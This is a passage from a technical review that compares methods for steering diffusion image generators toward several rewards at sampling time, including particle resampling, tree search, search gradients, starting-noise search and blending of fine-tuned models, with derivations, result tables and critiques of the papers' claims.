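Wang and colleagues choose the power so that the reweighted paths stay within a fixed KL divergence of the current ones. This limit, the "trust region" of the title, prevents one lucky path from dominating the training. They prove that moving towards the target this way steadily reduces the variance of the remaining weights, but the proof applies to the ideal update, not to the network's approximation of it.

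Their main image test again used Stable Diffusion v1.5 and ImageReward. The trust-region method ran four particles twice.

| Method | Total particles | ImageReward | GenEval | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 4 | 0.750 | 0.599 | 0.267 |
| Feynman-Kac steering | 4 | 0.718 | 0.553 | 0.261 |
| Best-of-N | 8 | 0.945 | 0.670 | 0.276 |
| Feynman-Kac steering | 8 | 0.930 | 0.630 | 0.270 |
| Trust-region method | 8 | 0.979 | 0.601 | 0.270 |

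The trust-region method scored highest on the reward it was trained on, but best-of-eight scored higher on the other two measures. Feynman-Kac steering scored lower than best-of-N at both sizes, whereas Singhal and colleagues, using four particles and the same generator and reward, had found that it scored 0.898 to best-of-N's 0.737. That disagreement is larger than the trust-region method's lead over best-of-eight, so it is unclear whether copying and dropping images reliably beats generating independent images and choosing the best when there are so few particles.

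### Reusing earlier runs

The SMC samplers above discard the information gathered during a run when it ends. Diffusion Tree Sampling (Jain and colleagues) stores every run in a tree. The nodes are noisy images, and each branch is one random denoising step. Each pass through the tree has four stages.

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, pick branches at random, with higher probability for those of higher estimated value, until reaching a node with room for another branch.
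2. **Expansion.** Add a new branch by taking one step with the base model.
3. **Rollout.** Continue with the base model to a finished image, and store the whole path.
4. **Backup.** Score the finished image, then update the value of every node on the way back to the root.

The backup uses the exponential average from the definition of V, so at a small alpha one good image among several poor ones is enough to give a node a high value. The method computes rewards only on finished images, so it doesn't rely on blurry estimates of the clean image. Information from near the end of one run improves the early choices in the next.

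Jain and colleagues prove that the samples approach the tilted distribution as the number of passes grows without limit. A greedy variant, which searches for a single high-scoring image, matched best-of-N on text-to-image generation with up to five times less computation. The advantage depends on running the same prompt many times, because the tree doesn't help on the first pass.

A stored tree could be especially useful with several rewards. If it keeps each finished image's separate scores, a user could change the weights and recompute all the values without generating new images. The tree would mainly contain images that suited the old weights, so a large change in the weights would still require new runs.

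### Looking ahead with quick previews

Kim, Shin and colleagues presented LiDAR, a way to guide particles without backpropagation, in *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* (ICML 2026). LiDAR first makes a few quick previews of finished images with a rough solver and scores them, then steers the accurate sampler towards those with high scores.

Bayes' rule shows why previews can replace a gradient through the network. Suppose the previews are y_1, …, y_k. The chance that y_j, with noise added, would become the current x_t is a simple bell curve, because the noising formula is known. The expected future reward at x_t is therefore approximately an average of the previews' rewards, weighted by these chances:

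Σ_j r(y_j) · p(x_t | y_j) / Σ_j p(x_t | y_j)

Its gradient with respect to x_t requires no backward pass through the generator or the reward functions. Every step of the run uses the same previews.

LiDAR improved results substantially with three previews of three steps each, and more and better previews improved them further. On SDXL, it matched the GenEval score of the latest gradient guidance method 9.5 times faster. Since it needs only the previews' scores, it also works with rewards that have no gradients, such as JPEG file size. However, a small set of previews may not include a picture that does well on all the rewards, in which case the guidance has no such picture to steer toward.

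### Evidence with several rewards

Most of these methods were developed with one reward at a time. Only Kim and colleagues' DAS paper tests image generation with two target rewards. Singhal, Singh, Yoon, Wang and their respective colleagues steered image generators with one reward per experiment, although other researchers have used Feynman-Kac steering with five rewards. Jain and colleagues' text-to-image examples use ImageReward, and LiDAR's main results do not combine rewards.

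Wang and colleagues combined two rewards, one for fluency and one for grammatical acceptability, in a model that generates text by diffusion. Compared with Feynman-Kac steering on the same number of generated texts, their method reduced perplexity (lower means more fluent) from 36.7 to 29.8. It also raised the acceptability score from 0.39 to 0.73, though the texts became less varied. The acceptability comparison isn't fair, because Feynman-Kac steering was given only the fluency reward.

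Any of these samplers can use a weighted sum in place of a single reward, but the sum doesn't account for how balanced the scores are. In the worked example at equal weights, particle 3, with scores of (1.0, 1.0), had the same chance of being copied as particle 1, with (1.6, 0.4). Samplers that need no gradients can easily target the worst reward instead, because the jumps that make such targets awkward for gradient methods don't affect them. If the resampling weights in the example used each particle's lower score instead of the sum, particle 3's share would rise from 27% to 68%, and particle 1's would fall from 27% to 8%.

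## Combining rewards that can only be queried for a score

Some rewards, such as JPEG file size or the grade from a vision-language model on another company's server, return a number but no gradient. One can train a differentiable approximation, but each reward needs its own. Copying high-scoring candidates and dropping low-scoring ones requires only scores, but it can only choose among the images that random denoising steps produce. A sampler can make better use of the same scores by estimating from them how to change the image to raise the reward.

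Each estimate uses reward queries, and a user who changes the weights normally needs a new run with new queries. *Sample Reward Soups* (Yao et al., ICLR 2026) describes a method, SRSoup, that shares queries among several weightings early in a run.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

At each step the network gives a mean μ, and the sampler normally adds noise with standard deviation σ_t. The average reward over the possible results is

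F(μ) = E[r(μ + σ_t z)]

where z is standard Gaussian noise. F is smooth even if r changes in jumps, because a small shift in μ only makes some results slightly more likely and others slightly less. To find its slope, write the average as an integral of r(x) times the bell curve around μ. Only the curve depends on μ, and its derivative is the curve itself times (x − μ) / σ_t². Since x − μ = σ_t z, this gives

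∇F(μ) = (1 / σ_t) · E[r(μ + σ_t z) z]

which Yao and colleagues call the search gradient. They estimate it by drawing N noises, scoring the N candidates, and averaging the noises with the scores as weights:

g = (1 / (N σ_t)) · Σ_n r(μ + σ_t z_n) z_n

Suppose an image is a single number, with μ = 1 and σ_t = 0.5. Noise samples of 1.2, 0.3, −0.5 and −1.0 produce candidates that score 0.9, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.0. The products of noise and score add up to 2.35, so g = 2.35 / (4 × 0.5), or about 1.18. The sampler moves the mean by σ_t² · g = 0.29, towards the candidates that scored higher.

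This is the same push as in an ordinary guided step with alpha = 1, except that the gradient is estimated. The sampler then uses the shifted mean as the next noisy image, without adding fresh noise. It therefore climbs towards a high expected reward rather than sampling from the reward-tilted distribution.

With the paper's usual N = 30, the estimate is crude because Stable Diffusion v1.5 works on 16,384 numbers per image, and 30 random directions cover very little of that space. If the reward were linear, the estimate would be right on average, but a single estimate would be about 23 times too long, with nearly all the excess perpendicular to the true direction. The perpendicular part does limited harm because it resembles ordinary noise. When the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the whole shift is about σ_t / √30 per number, or 18% of the noise that a random denoising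 step would add.

Yao and colleagues normalise each reward by its mean and standard deviation to put the rewards on a common scale. Subtracting the mean also makes the estimate more accurate. A constant added to every score cancels out on average, but with 30 noise samples it leaves a random error proportional to the constant. Raw PickScore values sit near 0.22 and differ by about 0.01, so without the subtraction this error would be much larger than the signal from those differences.

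The candidates are still noisy when the sampler scores them. The printed algorithm applies the reward directly to x_{t−1}, but according to the appendix, Yao and colleagues score each candidate's clean-image estimate. Search gradients don't require a differentiable reward, but they still depend on the blurry early predictions that misdirect reward guidance.

### Sharing queries between weightings

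The expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values, so the search gradient for a mixture of rewards at a given mean μ is exactly Σ_i w_i g_i, where w_i is the weight of reward i and g_i is its search gradient at μ. If the images for all the weightings had the same mean, one set of queries per reward would be enough for all of them. The means are the same only at the first step, but SRSoup treats them as approximately equal for the first K steps and shares the queries across weightings only during those steps.

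1. All the images for a prompt start from the same noise, one image per weighting. Among the weightings are those that put all the weight on a single reward. The images for these weightings are the *exemplars*.
2. At each of the first K steps, the sampler draws one set of N noises and adds it to the mean of every exemplar. It scores each exemplar's candidates only on that exemplar's own reward, which gives one search gradient g_i per reward.
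3. Each exemplar moves along its own search gradient.
4. Each mixed image gets its own mean μ from the network and moves along a weighted sum of the exemplars' search gradients, with a correction for the distance between them. This takes no queries.
5. After K steps, each mixed image makes its own N candidates at every step and scores them on all the rewards. The exemplars carry on as before and become the end points of the trade-off.

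The correction comes from treating an exemplar's candidates as if they had been drawn around the mixed image. Let c_i be the exemplar's mean. A candidate c_i + σ_t z_n lies at a distance of σ_t z_n + (c_i − μ) from the mixed image's mean, so the noise that would have produced it from μ is z_n + (c_i − μ) / σ_t. Putting this into the formula for g gives

g_i + (average score of the candidates) · (c_i − μ) / σ_t²

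After multiplication by the step size σ_t², the correction moves the mixed image towards an exemplar if its candidates scored above average and away from it if they scored below. If the average score and the weight are both 0.5, the mixed image moves a quarter of the way to the exemplar. Yao and colleagues divide by σ_t in their printed formula, whereas this derivation gives σ_t², so their correction is weaker. The correction also depends on the reward's zero point, and subtracting the candidates' own average from their scores makes it zero.

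### Why sharing works early and fails late

Yao and colleagues justify the sharing by how far the bell curves around the different means overlap. For one number in the image, with means d standard deviations apart, they measure the overlap by the Bhattacharyya coefficient,

exp(−d² / 8)

which is 1 when the curves coincide, 0.61 at d = 2 and 0.14 at d = 4. All the images start from the same noise, so the overlap begins at 1. It then falls for two reasons. The images drift apart as each follows its own rewards, and σ_t shrinks towards the end of the run, so the same distance amounts to more standard deviations.

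They measured this for the aesthetic score and compressibility. During the first 20 of 50 steps, more than half of the numbers had an overlap above 0.4, and later the overlap approached zero, so they set K to 20.

The overlap argument is weaker than it looks. A coefficient of 0.4 corresponds to means 2.7 standard deviations apart, which is not close. The paper's theorem bounds the statistical difference between N candidates from one curve and N candidates from another. At N = 30, this bound is useful only if the two images are within 0.07 standard deviations of each other in total, across all their numbers together. Yao and colleagues reply that the images can be compared number by number because the noise in each number is independent, but a reward scores the whole image.

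Sharing requires the reward's uphill direction to be similar at the exemplar and the mixed image, but the candidates need not be interchangeable. The directions can stay similar over longer distances if the reward's slope changes slowly, though whether they do must be tested by experiment. Yao and colleagues compared SRSoup with a version that left the first K steps unsteered and then used the true weighted sum. The unsteered version gave a much worse Pareto front, so the borrowed gradients carry useful information.

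### Counting the queries

Suppose there are M rewards and L weightings, including the M that use a single reward. Without sharing, a single-reward image needs N queries at each of T steps, and a mixed image needs N × M. The total per prompt is

NTM + NTM(L − M) = NTM(L − M + 1)

With T = 50, N = 30, M = 2 and L = 11, this comes to 3,000 × 10 = 30,000 queries.

With K = 20 shared steps, only the two exemplars need queries at first, which takes 20 × 30 × 2 = 1,200. Each of the remaining 30 steps needs 30 queries for each of the two exemplars and 60 for each of the nine mixed images, or 600 in all. That adds 18,000, for a total of 19,200. Sharing removes NKM(L − M) queries, so the fraction saved is

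(K / T) · (L − M) / (L − M + 1)

The saving is 32% for six weightings and 36% for eleven, and it approaches K / T = 40% as L grows. A user who already knows the right weights saves nothing, because the two exemplars for a single mixed image need 1,200 queries during the shared steps, the same number as steering the image directly.

In Yao and colleagues' timings for six weightings, sharing cut the queries by 32%, from 15,000 to 10,200, but the time per prompt by only 27%, from 28.8 to 21.1 minutes. Most of the time is spent decoding candidates into pixels. In one breakdown, decoding took 19.2 of 20.4 minutes and scoring took 0.8. A run without sharing can decode a mixed image's candidate once and score it on both rewards, so halving its queries would not halve its decoding. With a slow reward, such as a large vision-language model, the percentage saved in time would be closer to the percentage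 saved in queries.

For a fixed set of weightings, the paper's formula gives a number of queries that is linear in L and grows at most linearly in M. This contradicts the abstract, which states that the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of reward functions. L itself grows roughly exponentially if the user covers every combination of weights with a fine grid. In steps of 0.1, the number of weightings rises from 11 for two rewards to 3,003 for six. Yao and colleagues' conference slides correctly attribute the growth to the number of combinations.

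The number of queries SRSoup needs still grows with the number of weightings unless it shares every step. With four rewards and 286 weightings, SRSoup reduces the queries per prompt from about 1.7 million to about 1.0 million. Setting K = T would reduce them to NTM = 6,000 for any number of weightings, but the images would then rely on borrowed gradients through the last step.

### How well the sharing works

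The main experiments used Stable Diffusion v1.5 and paired the aesthetic score with compressibility, HPSv2 or PickScore. Yao and colleagues compared SRSoup with unshared weighted-sum guidance at six weightings, measuring the hypervolume each reached for a given number of queries. To reach the same hypervolume, the unshared version needed 1.8 times as many queries as SRSoup when the second reward was compressibility or PickScore, and 2.7 times as many when it was HPSv2.

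These factors are larger than the query formula alone predicts, since sharing 20 steps at equal N reduces the count by a factor of only about 1.5. They are larger because SRSoup kept N = 30 and varied K between 10 and 50, while the unshared version used only 6 to 26 noises per step to reach similar totals, which made its gradients noisier. This is a fair comparison of two ways to use a limited number of queries, and it suggests that reusing a good estimate from a neighbouring image is often better than computing a noisier one for each image.

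For aesthetic score and compressibility, changing K and N had the expected effects. With N fixed at 30, sharing all 50 steps still gave a reasonable range of trade-offs. Switching to the true weighted sum earlier improved them, but reducing K below 20 helped little. With K fixed at 30, results improved as N rose from 10 to 20 to 30. The right N also depends on the prompt. At N = 20, the sampler made "snail" images compress well but did less well on "hippopotamus", which improved with more queries. Yao and colleagues suggest giving harder prompts more of the query budget, but they did not test this.

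They also ran the aesthetic score, HPSv2 and PickScore together, with 13 weightings. SRSoup produced a better front than rewarded soups made from models fine-tuned in three different ways, and it beat them on all the pairs too. It also raised both target rewards on the newer generators SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. However, SRSoup takes about 20 minutes per prompt, while the fine-tuned models generate images at ordinary speed. The comparisons also don't measure how much sharing saves with three rewards.

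Only one of the four rewards, compressibility, lacks a gradient. A sampler could have used the true gradients of the other three, but Yao and colleagues did not compare SRSoup with DAS or other samplers that do this. The case for search gradients therefore rests mostly on compressibility, which is fairly easy to improve because smoothing any part of an image makes the file smaller.

### Searching the starting noise

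A score-only reward can also guide a search for better starting noise; *ReNO* uses gradients for this search. The reward is then computed on finished images, but testing each candidate noise requires a full run of the generator.

SDXL's starting noise consists of 65,536 numbers, too many for a search with a few hundred queries to explore fully. *Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) searches only the coarse part of the noise, because most of the fine part hardly affects the picture. Ye and colleagues attribute this to images having most of their power in coarse patterns. A small change to the starting noise shrinks along with the noise until the image signal outweighs the noise at that scale, and from then on the generator preserves it. Coarse patterns reach that point sooner, so changes to them shrink less. If the power of images at spatial frequency ω falls as ω^(−b),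 the effect of a change falls as ω^(−b/2). Ye and colleagues measured b at about 1.29 for SDXL's compressed images, so a change at 16 times the frequency has about a sixth of the effect.

The search works as follows.

1. Draw a starting noise and split it by a wavelet transform, which separates coarse patterns from fine detail. Four levels of splitting leave 256 coarse numbers for SDXL. Freeze the rest.
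2. Draw 10 sets of coarse numbers from a bell curve, combine each with the frozen detail, generate the 10 images and score them.
3. Keep the best five found so far, and set the bell curve's mean and variance to those of the five.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget of 200 queries runs out, then generate the final image from the last bell curve.

This is the cross-entropy method, a simple evolutionary algorithm. When optimizing the aesthetic score on SDXL, it reached 6.49. Searching all the frequencies in the same way gave 5.96, and searching a random subspace of the same reduced size gave 5.66, so reducing the search space helps only if the subspace is well chosen.

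Spectral Evolution Search improves modestly on best-of-N, which generates independent images and keeps the best one. In the main comparison on SDXL, best-of-N with 200 images scored 6.35 on the aesthetic score and 1.54 on ImageReward, against 6.55 and 1.62 for Spectral Evolution Search. The advantage grew with the budget, because best-of-N levelled off after about 200 queries while the evolutionary search was still improving at 1,000. Random search among the coarse numbers alone had an aesthetic score of 6.28, no better than best-of-N. The coarse subspace therefore seems to help because it leaves fewer means and variances to estimate, and five survivors are too few to estimate 65,536 of each well.

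Ye and colleagues cut the time by about 85%. During the search, they scored quick previews made with a four-step version of the generator, and they ran all the steps only for the final image. The previews only need to put the candidates in roughly the right order, because the algorithm uses scores only to rank them. Ye and colleagues also tried a reward that really does provide only a score, a vision-language model told to grade images from 0 to 10 as a photographer, an artist, a researcher or a designer would. Images chosen for the researcher lost their background clutter, and those for the photographer gained stronger contrast between light and shadow. The paper shows these results as example pictures and does not measure the effect.

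Other searches over the starting noise do about as well. *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models* (Schweiger, Cremers and Ram, 2026) spends a fifth of the budget on random starting noises, then searches in boxes around the best ones. A box grows by half after repeated successes and shrinks after repeated failures. The paper compares methods on 200 prompts, with the same amount of denoising for each method and one reward per run.

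| Method | Reward queries | ImageReward, SD v1.5 | HPSv2, SD v1.5 | ImageReward, SDXL-Lightning | HPSv2, SDXL-Lightning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starts, keep the best | 400 | 1.44 | 0.302 | 1.54 | 0.324 |
| Small random changes to the best noise | 400 | 1.50 | 0.313 | 1.59 | 0.332 |
| Evolution strategy | 400 | 1.56 | 0.319 | 1.67 | 0.344 |
| Trust-region search | 400 | 1.62 | 0.322 | 1.66 | 0.340 |
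| DAS | 2,400 | 1.51 | 0.306 | 1.61 | 0.327 |

The evolution strategy in the table adjusts all the numbers in the noise, including fine detail, and still did slightly better on SDXL-Lightning. Evolutionary search can therefore work without being confined to coarse patterns. An earlier paper, *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025), reports that evolutionary searches need 55% to 76% less graphics memory than gradient methods and run 72% to 80% faster. *MIRA* (2025) adjusts the starting noise by learning from pairs of better and worse images, so it can also use JPEG compressibility as a reward.

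Ye and colleagues steered towards one reward at a time. Their evolutionary search could target a weighted sum or the worst reward without modification, but every new weighting would need another search. Covering 11 weightings of two rewards would take 4,000 queries per prompt, compared with 19,200 for SRSoup. Each of the nine mixed searches takes 400 queries, because both rewards score all 200 images, and each of the two single-reward searches takes 200. The 11 searches require 2,200 finished images, or 110,000 denoising steps at full length, while SRSoup needs fewer than 12,000 passes through the network. Four-step previews would reduce the evolutionary search's total to about 9,000 steps. Neither paper compares the two methods, so it is unclear which gives better images for the same computation.

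In the closest test of noise search with several objectives, Schweiger and colleagues asked a generator for molecules with given values of three or six chemical properties, and measured the average distance from those values. With six properties, the distance fell from 1.15 for the base model to 0.93 with a gradient method, 0.62 with random starts and 0.55 with trust-region search. They suspect that the gradients for different properties conflicted and left the gradient method stuck near bad starting points. If the same happens with images, a search that uses only scores may be worth considering even for rewards that have gradients.

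## Combining models that were each trained for one preference

All the samplers described so far compute rewards during generation, and they must do so again for every image. A fine-tuned model avoids this computation but suits only one set of reward weights. A compromise is to fine-tune one copy of the base model for each reward and mix the copies at sampling time, in proportions the user chooses. The sampler then needs no reward queries or gradients, and the user can change the proportions without retraining. The main question is how closely such a mixture matches a model fine-tuned on the weighted sum of the rewards.

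### Averaging the parameters

*Rewarded Soups* (Ramé, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) averages the networks themselves. If θ_i stands for all the parameters of the model aligned to reward r_i, the mixed network has the parameters

θ = w_1 θ_1 + w_2 θ_2 + … + w_m θ_m

The result is a single ordinary network, so it generates images as fast as the base model. All the aligned models must share one architecture.

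Averaging the models' parameters can work because the models start from the same base. If fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly, the network's output changes roughly in proportion, so averaging parameters gives about the same result as averaging outputs. With larger changes, interactions between parameters can make the two results differ. Suppose a tiny network outputs a · b, and the base model has a = b = 0. One copy learns to output 1 by setting a = b = 1, and another by setting a = b = −1. Averaging their parameters gives a = b = 0, which is the base model again, so the output is 0 instead of 1.

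### Averaging the denoising directions

Diffusion Blend avoids this problem by running every aligned model on the same noisy image and averaging their outputs. Cheng and colleagues justify the method by working out how a reward changes the score of noisy images.

Suppose we could draw finished images y from the reward-tilted distribution and add noise to them. The density of the result would be

p*_t(x_t) ∝ Σ_y p_base(y) · exp(r(y) / alpha) · p(x_t | y)

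Bayes' rule lets us replace p_base(y) · p(x_t | y) with p_t(x_t) · p(y | x_t), where p_t is the base model's distribution of noisy images. This gives

p*_t(x_t) ∝ p_t(x_t) · E[exp(r(x_0) / alpha) | x_t]

Taking the logarithm and then the gradient turns the product into a sum:

∇ log p*_t(x_t) = ∇ log p_t(x_t) + ∇ log E[exp(r(x_0) / alpha) | x_t]

The last term, the *control term*, is the gradient of the value V divided by alpha. A perfectly aligned model has learned to add it to the base model's score.

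As with V, the control term for a weighted sum of rewards does not equal the weighted sum of the separate control terms. Cheng and colleagues therefore swap the expectation and the exponential, which replaces log E[exp(r / alpha)] with E[r / alpha]. The control term for the weighted sum then becomes the weighted sum of the control terms that the aligned models have learned. Since the weights add to 1, the sampler only has to take the weighted average of the aligned models' scores.

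Cheng and colleagues also bound the error that the swap introduces in each control term. They split the reward into a part that x_t determines and a random remainder. The bound is the sum of two terms. The first is the remainder's sensitivity to changes in x_t, multiplied by the spread of exp(r / alpha) relative to its average. The second measures how much the distribution of possible rewards changes shape, rather than just shifting, as x_t changes. The bound is zero if the reward is a predictable quantity plus independent noise, and it should shrink late in a run, when x_t nearly determines the finished image.

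Cheng and colleagues warn that the method may fail when alpha is very small. Their experiments use alpha = 0.1. The error in the blend itself can be smaller than the bound, because any errors the separate control terms share with the combined term cancel out.

The paper gives three algorithms.

- **Blending rewards.** At every step, the sampler runs all the aligned models and averages their outputs with the user's weights. Two rewards double the computation.
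- **Changing the strength.** The sampler uses the base model's score plus k times the difference between the aligned and base scores. With k = 0 it reproduces the base model, with k = 1 the aligned model, and with k = 2 it aims at half the original alpha.
- **Choosing at random.** At every step, the sampler picks one aligned model, with probabilities equal to the weights, and runs only that one. This costs no more than the base model.

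The random choices average out when the steps are small. If two models propose means that differ by d, choosing between them at equal weights adds variance of d² / 4. Halving the step size halves d, so this extra variance falls to a quarter, while the variance of the fresh noise normally added at each step only halves. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in the limit of infinitely small steps, random choice and averaging give the same distribution of images. Random choice can't replace the strength control, because for k above 1 the base model's weight is negative and a probability can't be.

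### Blending against separate fine-tuning

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on ImageReward and on VILA, using 25 prompts about coloured objects such as "A red colored car". They tested the mixtures on 1,000 new prompts of the same kind. As a benchmark, they also fine-tuned a separate model on each weighted sum. Each table cell gives the average ImageReward score, then the average rescaled VILA score.

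| Method | ImageReward weight 0.2 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.8 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.22, −0.14 | −0.22, −0.14 | −0.22, −0.14 | 5.46 |
| Separate fine-tuning | 0.24, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.14 | 0.43, −0.11 | 5.46 |
| Diffusion Blend, averaging | 0.05, 0.38 | 0.27, 0.21 | 0.36, −0.01 | 11.11 |
| Diffusion Blend, random choice | 0.07, 0.36 | 0.31, 0.14 | 0.37, −0.04 | 5.64 |
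| Rewarded soups | −0.20, 0.23 | −0.12, −0.04 | 0.21, −0.14 | 5.46 |
| CoDe | 0.16, 0.00 | 0.30, −0.04 | 0.41, −0.10 | 185.26 |
| Gradient guidance | −0.25, 0.32 | −0.08, 0.14 | 0.21, −0.04 | 121.58 |

At equal weights, the weighted total is 0.24 for both averaging and separate fine-tuning. At the other two weightings, averaging scores 0.03 to 0.04 lower than separate fine-tuning. Random choice does almost as well as averaging and takes half the time. Mixing the models' parameters equally gains only 0.10 on each reward over the base model.

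Cheng and colleagues state that Diffusion Blend consistently beats the other methods, but the table contains an exception. At a weight of 0.8, CoDe, which repeatedly keeps the best of several candidates, has a weighted total of 0.31 against 0.29 for Diffusion Blend's averaging, though it takes 17 times as long.

The relative advantage of averaging over rewarded soups grows with the number of rewards. Cheng and colleagues mixed two, three and four models at equal weights, adding compressibility as the third reward and PickScore as the fourth. The average gain per reward was 0.46, 0.45 and 0.41 with averaging, and 0.14, 0.07 and 0.05 with rewarded soups. With four rewards, averaging still improved all four.

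Compressibility and VILA are conflicting rewards. The model fine-tuned for compressibility alone scored 1.52 on compressibility and −0.40 on VILA. An equal blend scored 1.00 and 0.18, compared with 0.30 and 0.02 for rewarded soups and 0.22 and 0.03 for CoDe.

The direct comparison with separate fine-tuning covers only prompts about coloured objects. Cheng and colleagues also trained on the 550 GenEval prompts, which include counting and spatial positions, and tested on 700 new ones. An equal blend raised ImageReward from −0.20 to 0.13 and VILA from −0.04 to 0.47, but they did not train separate models on the weighted sums for this comparison. They tested only one prompt on SDXL, a larger generator.

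They tested the strength control with ImageReward alone. As k changed, the average reward closely followed that of models retrained at each strength. In some cases, setting k above 1 corrected the colour of an object that the retrained model had drawn in the wrong colour.

### Weighting each model by its precision

Averaging the means of two denoising steps is natural when both steps add the same amount of noise. Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, give a rule that also covers unequal noise. They multiply the aligned models' step distributions, each raised to the power of its weight:

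p_w(x_{t−1} | x_t) ∝ p_1(x_{t−1} | x_t)^{w_1} · … · p_m(x_{t−1} | x_t)^{w_m}

If every step is a bell curve with mean μ_i and variance σ_i², so is the product, with

1 / σ_w² = Σ_i w_i / σ_i²

μ_w = σ_w² · Σ_i w_i μ_i / σ_i²

This is a precision-weighted average, where precision is the inverse of variance. Suppose the image is a single number and the user weights appeal and prompt match equally. The appeal model gives a mean of 1 with variance 0.04, and the prompt model gives a mean of 2 with variance 0.01. The weighted precisions are 0.5 / 0.04 = 12.5 and 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, for a total of 62.5. The new variance is 1 / 62.5 = 0.016, and the new mean is 0.016 × (12.5 × 1 + 50 × 2) = 1.8. A plain average would give 1.5. When the variances are equal, the rule reduces to Diffusion Blend.

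Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with ImageReward and VILA, generating 32 images for each of 25 test prompts. The last row of the table comes from the first version of the Diffusion Blend paper, in which Cheng and colleagues used the same prompts and also generated 32 images for each.

| Method | ImageReward weight 0.2 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.8 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
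| Base model | 0.22, −0.15 | 0.22, −0.15 | 0.22, −0.15 | 5.08 |
| Precision-weighted rule | 0.40, 0.52 | 0.61, 0.26 | 0.65, 0.02 | 10.14 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.24, 0.37 | 0.38, 0.04 | 0.65, −0.12 | 5.08 |
| CoDe | 0.40, 0.05 | 0.60, 0.01 | 0.66, −0.07 | 185.26 |
| Gradient guidance | 0.21, 0.42 | 0.23, 0.23 | 0.27, 0.00 | 121.58 |
| Diffusion Blend | 0.43, 0.54 | 0.70, 0.32 | 0.83, 0.03 | 11.11 |

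The precision-weighted rule has the highest weighted total among the methods Zhang and colleagues list, though its lead over CoDe at a weight of 0.8 is only 0.01. They did not compare it with Diffusion Blend, saying that Diffusion Blend requires equal variances and their two models had different ones. Diffusion Blend's published scores are higher in all six places. Different training runs could explain the gap, so the table doesn't show which rule is better. It also provides no evidence that precision weighting helps.

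Zhang and colleagues copied the CoDe and gradient-guidance results from the Diffusion Blend paper. All eight of their base-model and rewarded-soups scores also match that paper's to two decimals. If they copied the rewarded-soups scores too, those scores come from mixing different aligned models than the ones used for the precision-weighted row.

The variances were unequal because Zhang and colleagues set the sampler's noise parameter to 1.0 for the VILA model and 0.8 for the ImageReward model, not because of the rewards. In this kind of sampler, the standard deviation of the fresh noise is proportional to that parameter, so the ImageReward model's variance was 0.64 times the VILA model's. At nominally equal weights, the rule therefore gives the ImageReward model 61% of the influence on the mean. Users would have to account for such settings when they choose weights.

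### What the running times leave out

Blending is the fastest of the three methods, taking about twice as long as the base model, while gradient guidance takes about 22 times as long and CoDe 34 times. These factors depend on the set-up. CoDe ran with 20 candidates, and Singhal and colleagues measured gradient guidance at only about eight times the base model's time.

The timings also exclude training. Cheng and colleagues report about 96,000 generated images for the fine-tuning on coloured objects. If each of the two models needed that many, generating the 192,000 images at 5.46 seconds apiece would take about 290 hours of computing. Blending saves 110 seconds per image over gradient guidance, so it would recover that time after roughly 9,500 images, or more if the updates to the network are counted. That is a small number for a service with many users, but steering the base model takes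 less computing time for someone who wants only a few pictures scored by an unusual reward.

### The claim of no approximation error

Zhang and colleagues claim that, unlike Diffusion Blend, their rule introduces no approximation error. This is true of the objective they chose, which differs from the usual one. At each noisy image x_t, they look for the step distribution p that maximises

E_p[Q(x_{t−1})] − alpha · KL(p ‖ p_base), with Q(x_{t−1}) = E[r(x_0) | x_{t−1}]

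Here p_base is the base model's step from x_t, and Q is the expected reward if the base model finishes the image from x_{t−1}. The solution multiplies the base model's step probabilities by exp(Q / alpha). Because Q is an average, the Q of a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of their separate Qs, and the product rule follows exactly.

The original reward-tilted distribution requires exp(V / alpha) instead, where V contains the average of an exponential. This difference can change which step is more likely. Suppose the base model is equally likely to step to either of two noisy images. The safe one always leads to a picture with reward 0.5. The risky one leads to a picture with reward 1 in 10% of cases and 0 otherwise. With alpha = 0.1, the step-level objective makes the safe image e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the risky one. Under the tilted distribution, the risky image is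 about 15 times as likely as the safe one, because outcomes with reward 1 are weighted by e¹⁰.

The step-level objective therefore builds in the same swap that Cheng and colleagues treat as an approximation. It doesn't solve the original problem exactly, but one could still prefer it because it avoids relying on rare outcomes.

The experiment also departs from the theorem, which assumes that each aligned model is optimal for the step-level objective and that all started from the same base distribution at every step. Zhang and colleagues trained their models with DPOK, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards finished images and penalises divergence at each step. A perfect DPOK model would follow V, so multiplying two of them reintroduces Diffusion Blend's error. The two models also had different noise settings, so they did not share a base distribution.

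*DERADIFF* (2026) uses the same sampler but justifies it differently. It starts from the fact that, for finished images, multiplying the aligned models' distributions, each raised to the power of its weight, gives the tilted distribution for the weighted sum of the rewards. It then applies the same formula to each denoising step, where the formula is only an approximation, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

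### Subtracting an unwanted model

These methods need a model aligned to each thing the user wants. Sometimes it is easier to find a model that has the fault the user wants to avoid, such as a community model that draws everything as anime. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Gradient Guidance for Test-Time Multi-Preference Alignment of Diffusion Models*, make use of both kinds. Contrastive Gradient Guidance (CGG) represents each preference by a wanted and an unwanted model, and combines the scores as

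s = s_anchor + Σ_i k_i · (s_wanted,i − s_unwanted,i)

The anchor, usually the base model, keeps the images realistic, and k_i sets the strength of each preference. The stated target for finished images is

p*(x) = p_anchor(x) · Π_i (p_wanted,i(x) / p_unwanted,i(x))^{k_i} / Z

If a wanted model generates an image eight times as often as its unwanted partner, then at k = 1 the pair multiplies that image's relative probability by eight. The logarithm of this ratio therefore acts as a reward, although no reward function is involved. The formula reduces to Diffusion Blend when the base model is both the anchor and every unwanted model, and the strengths add up to 1.

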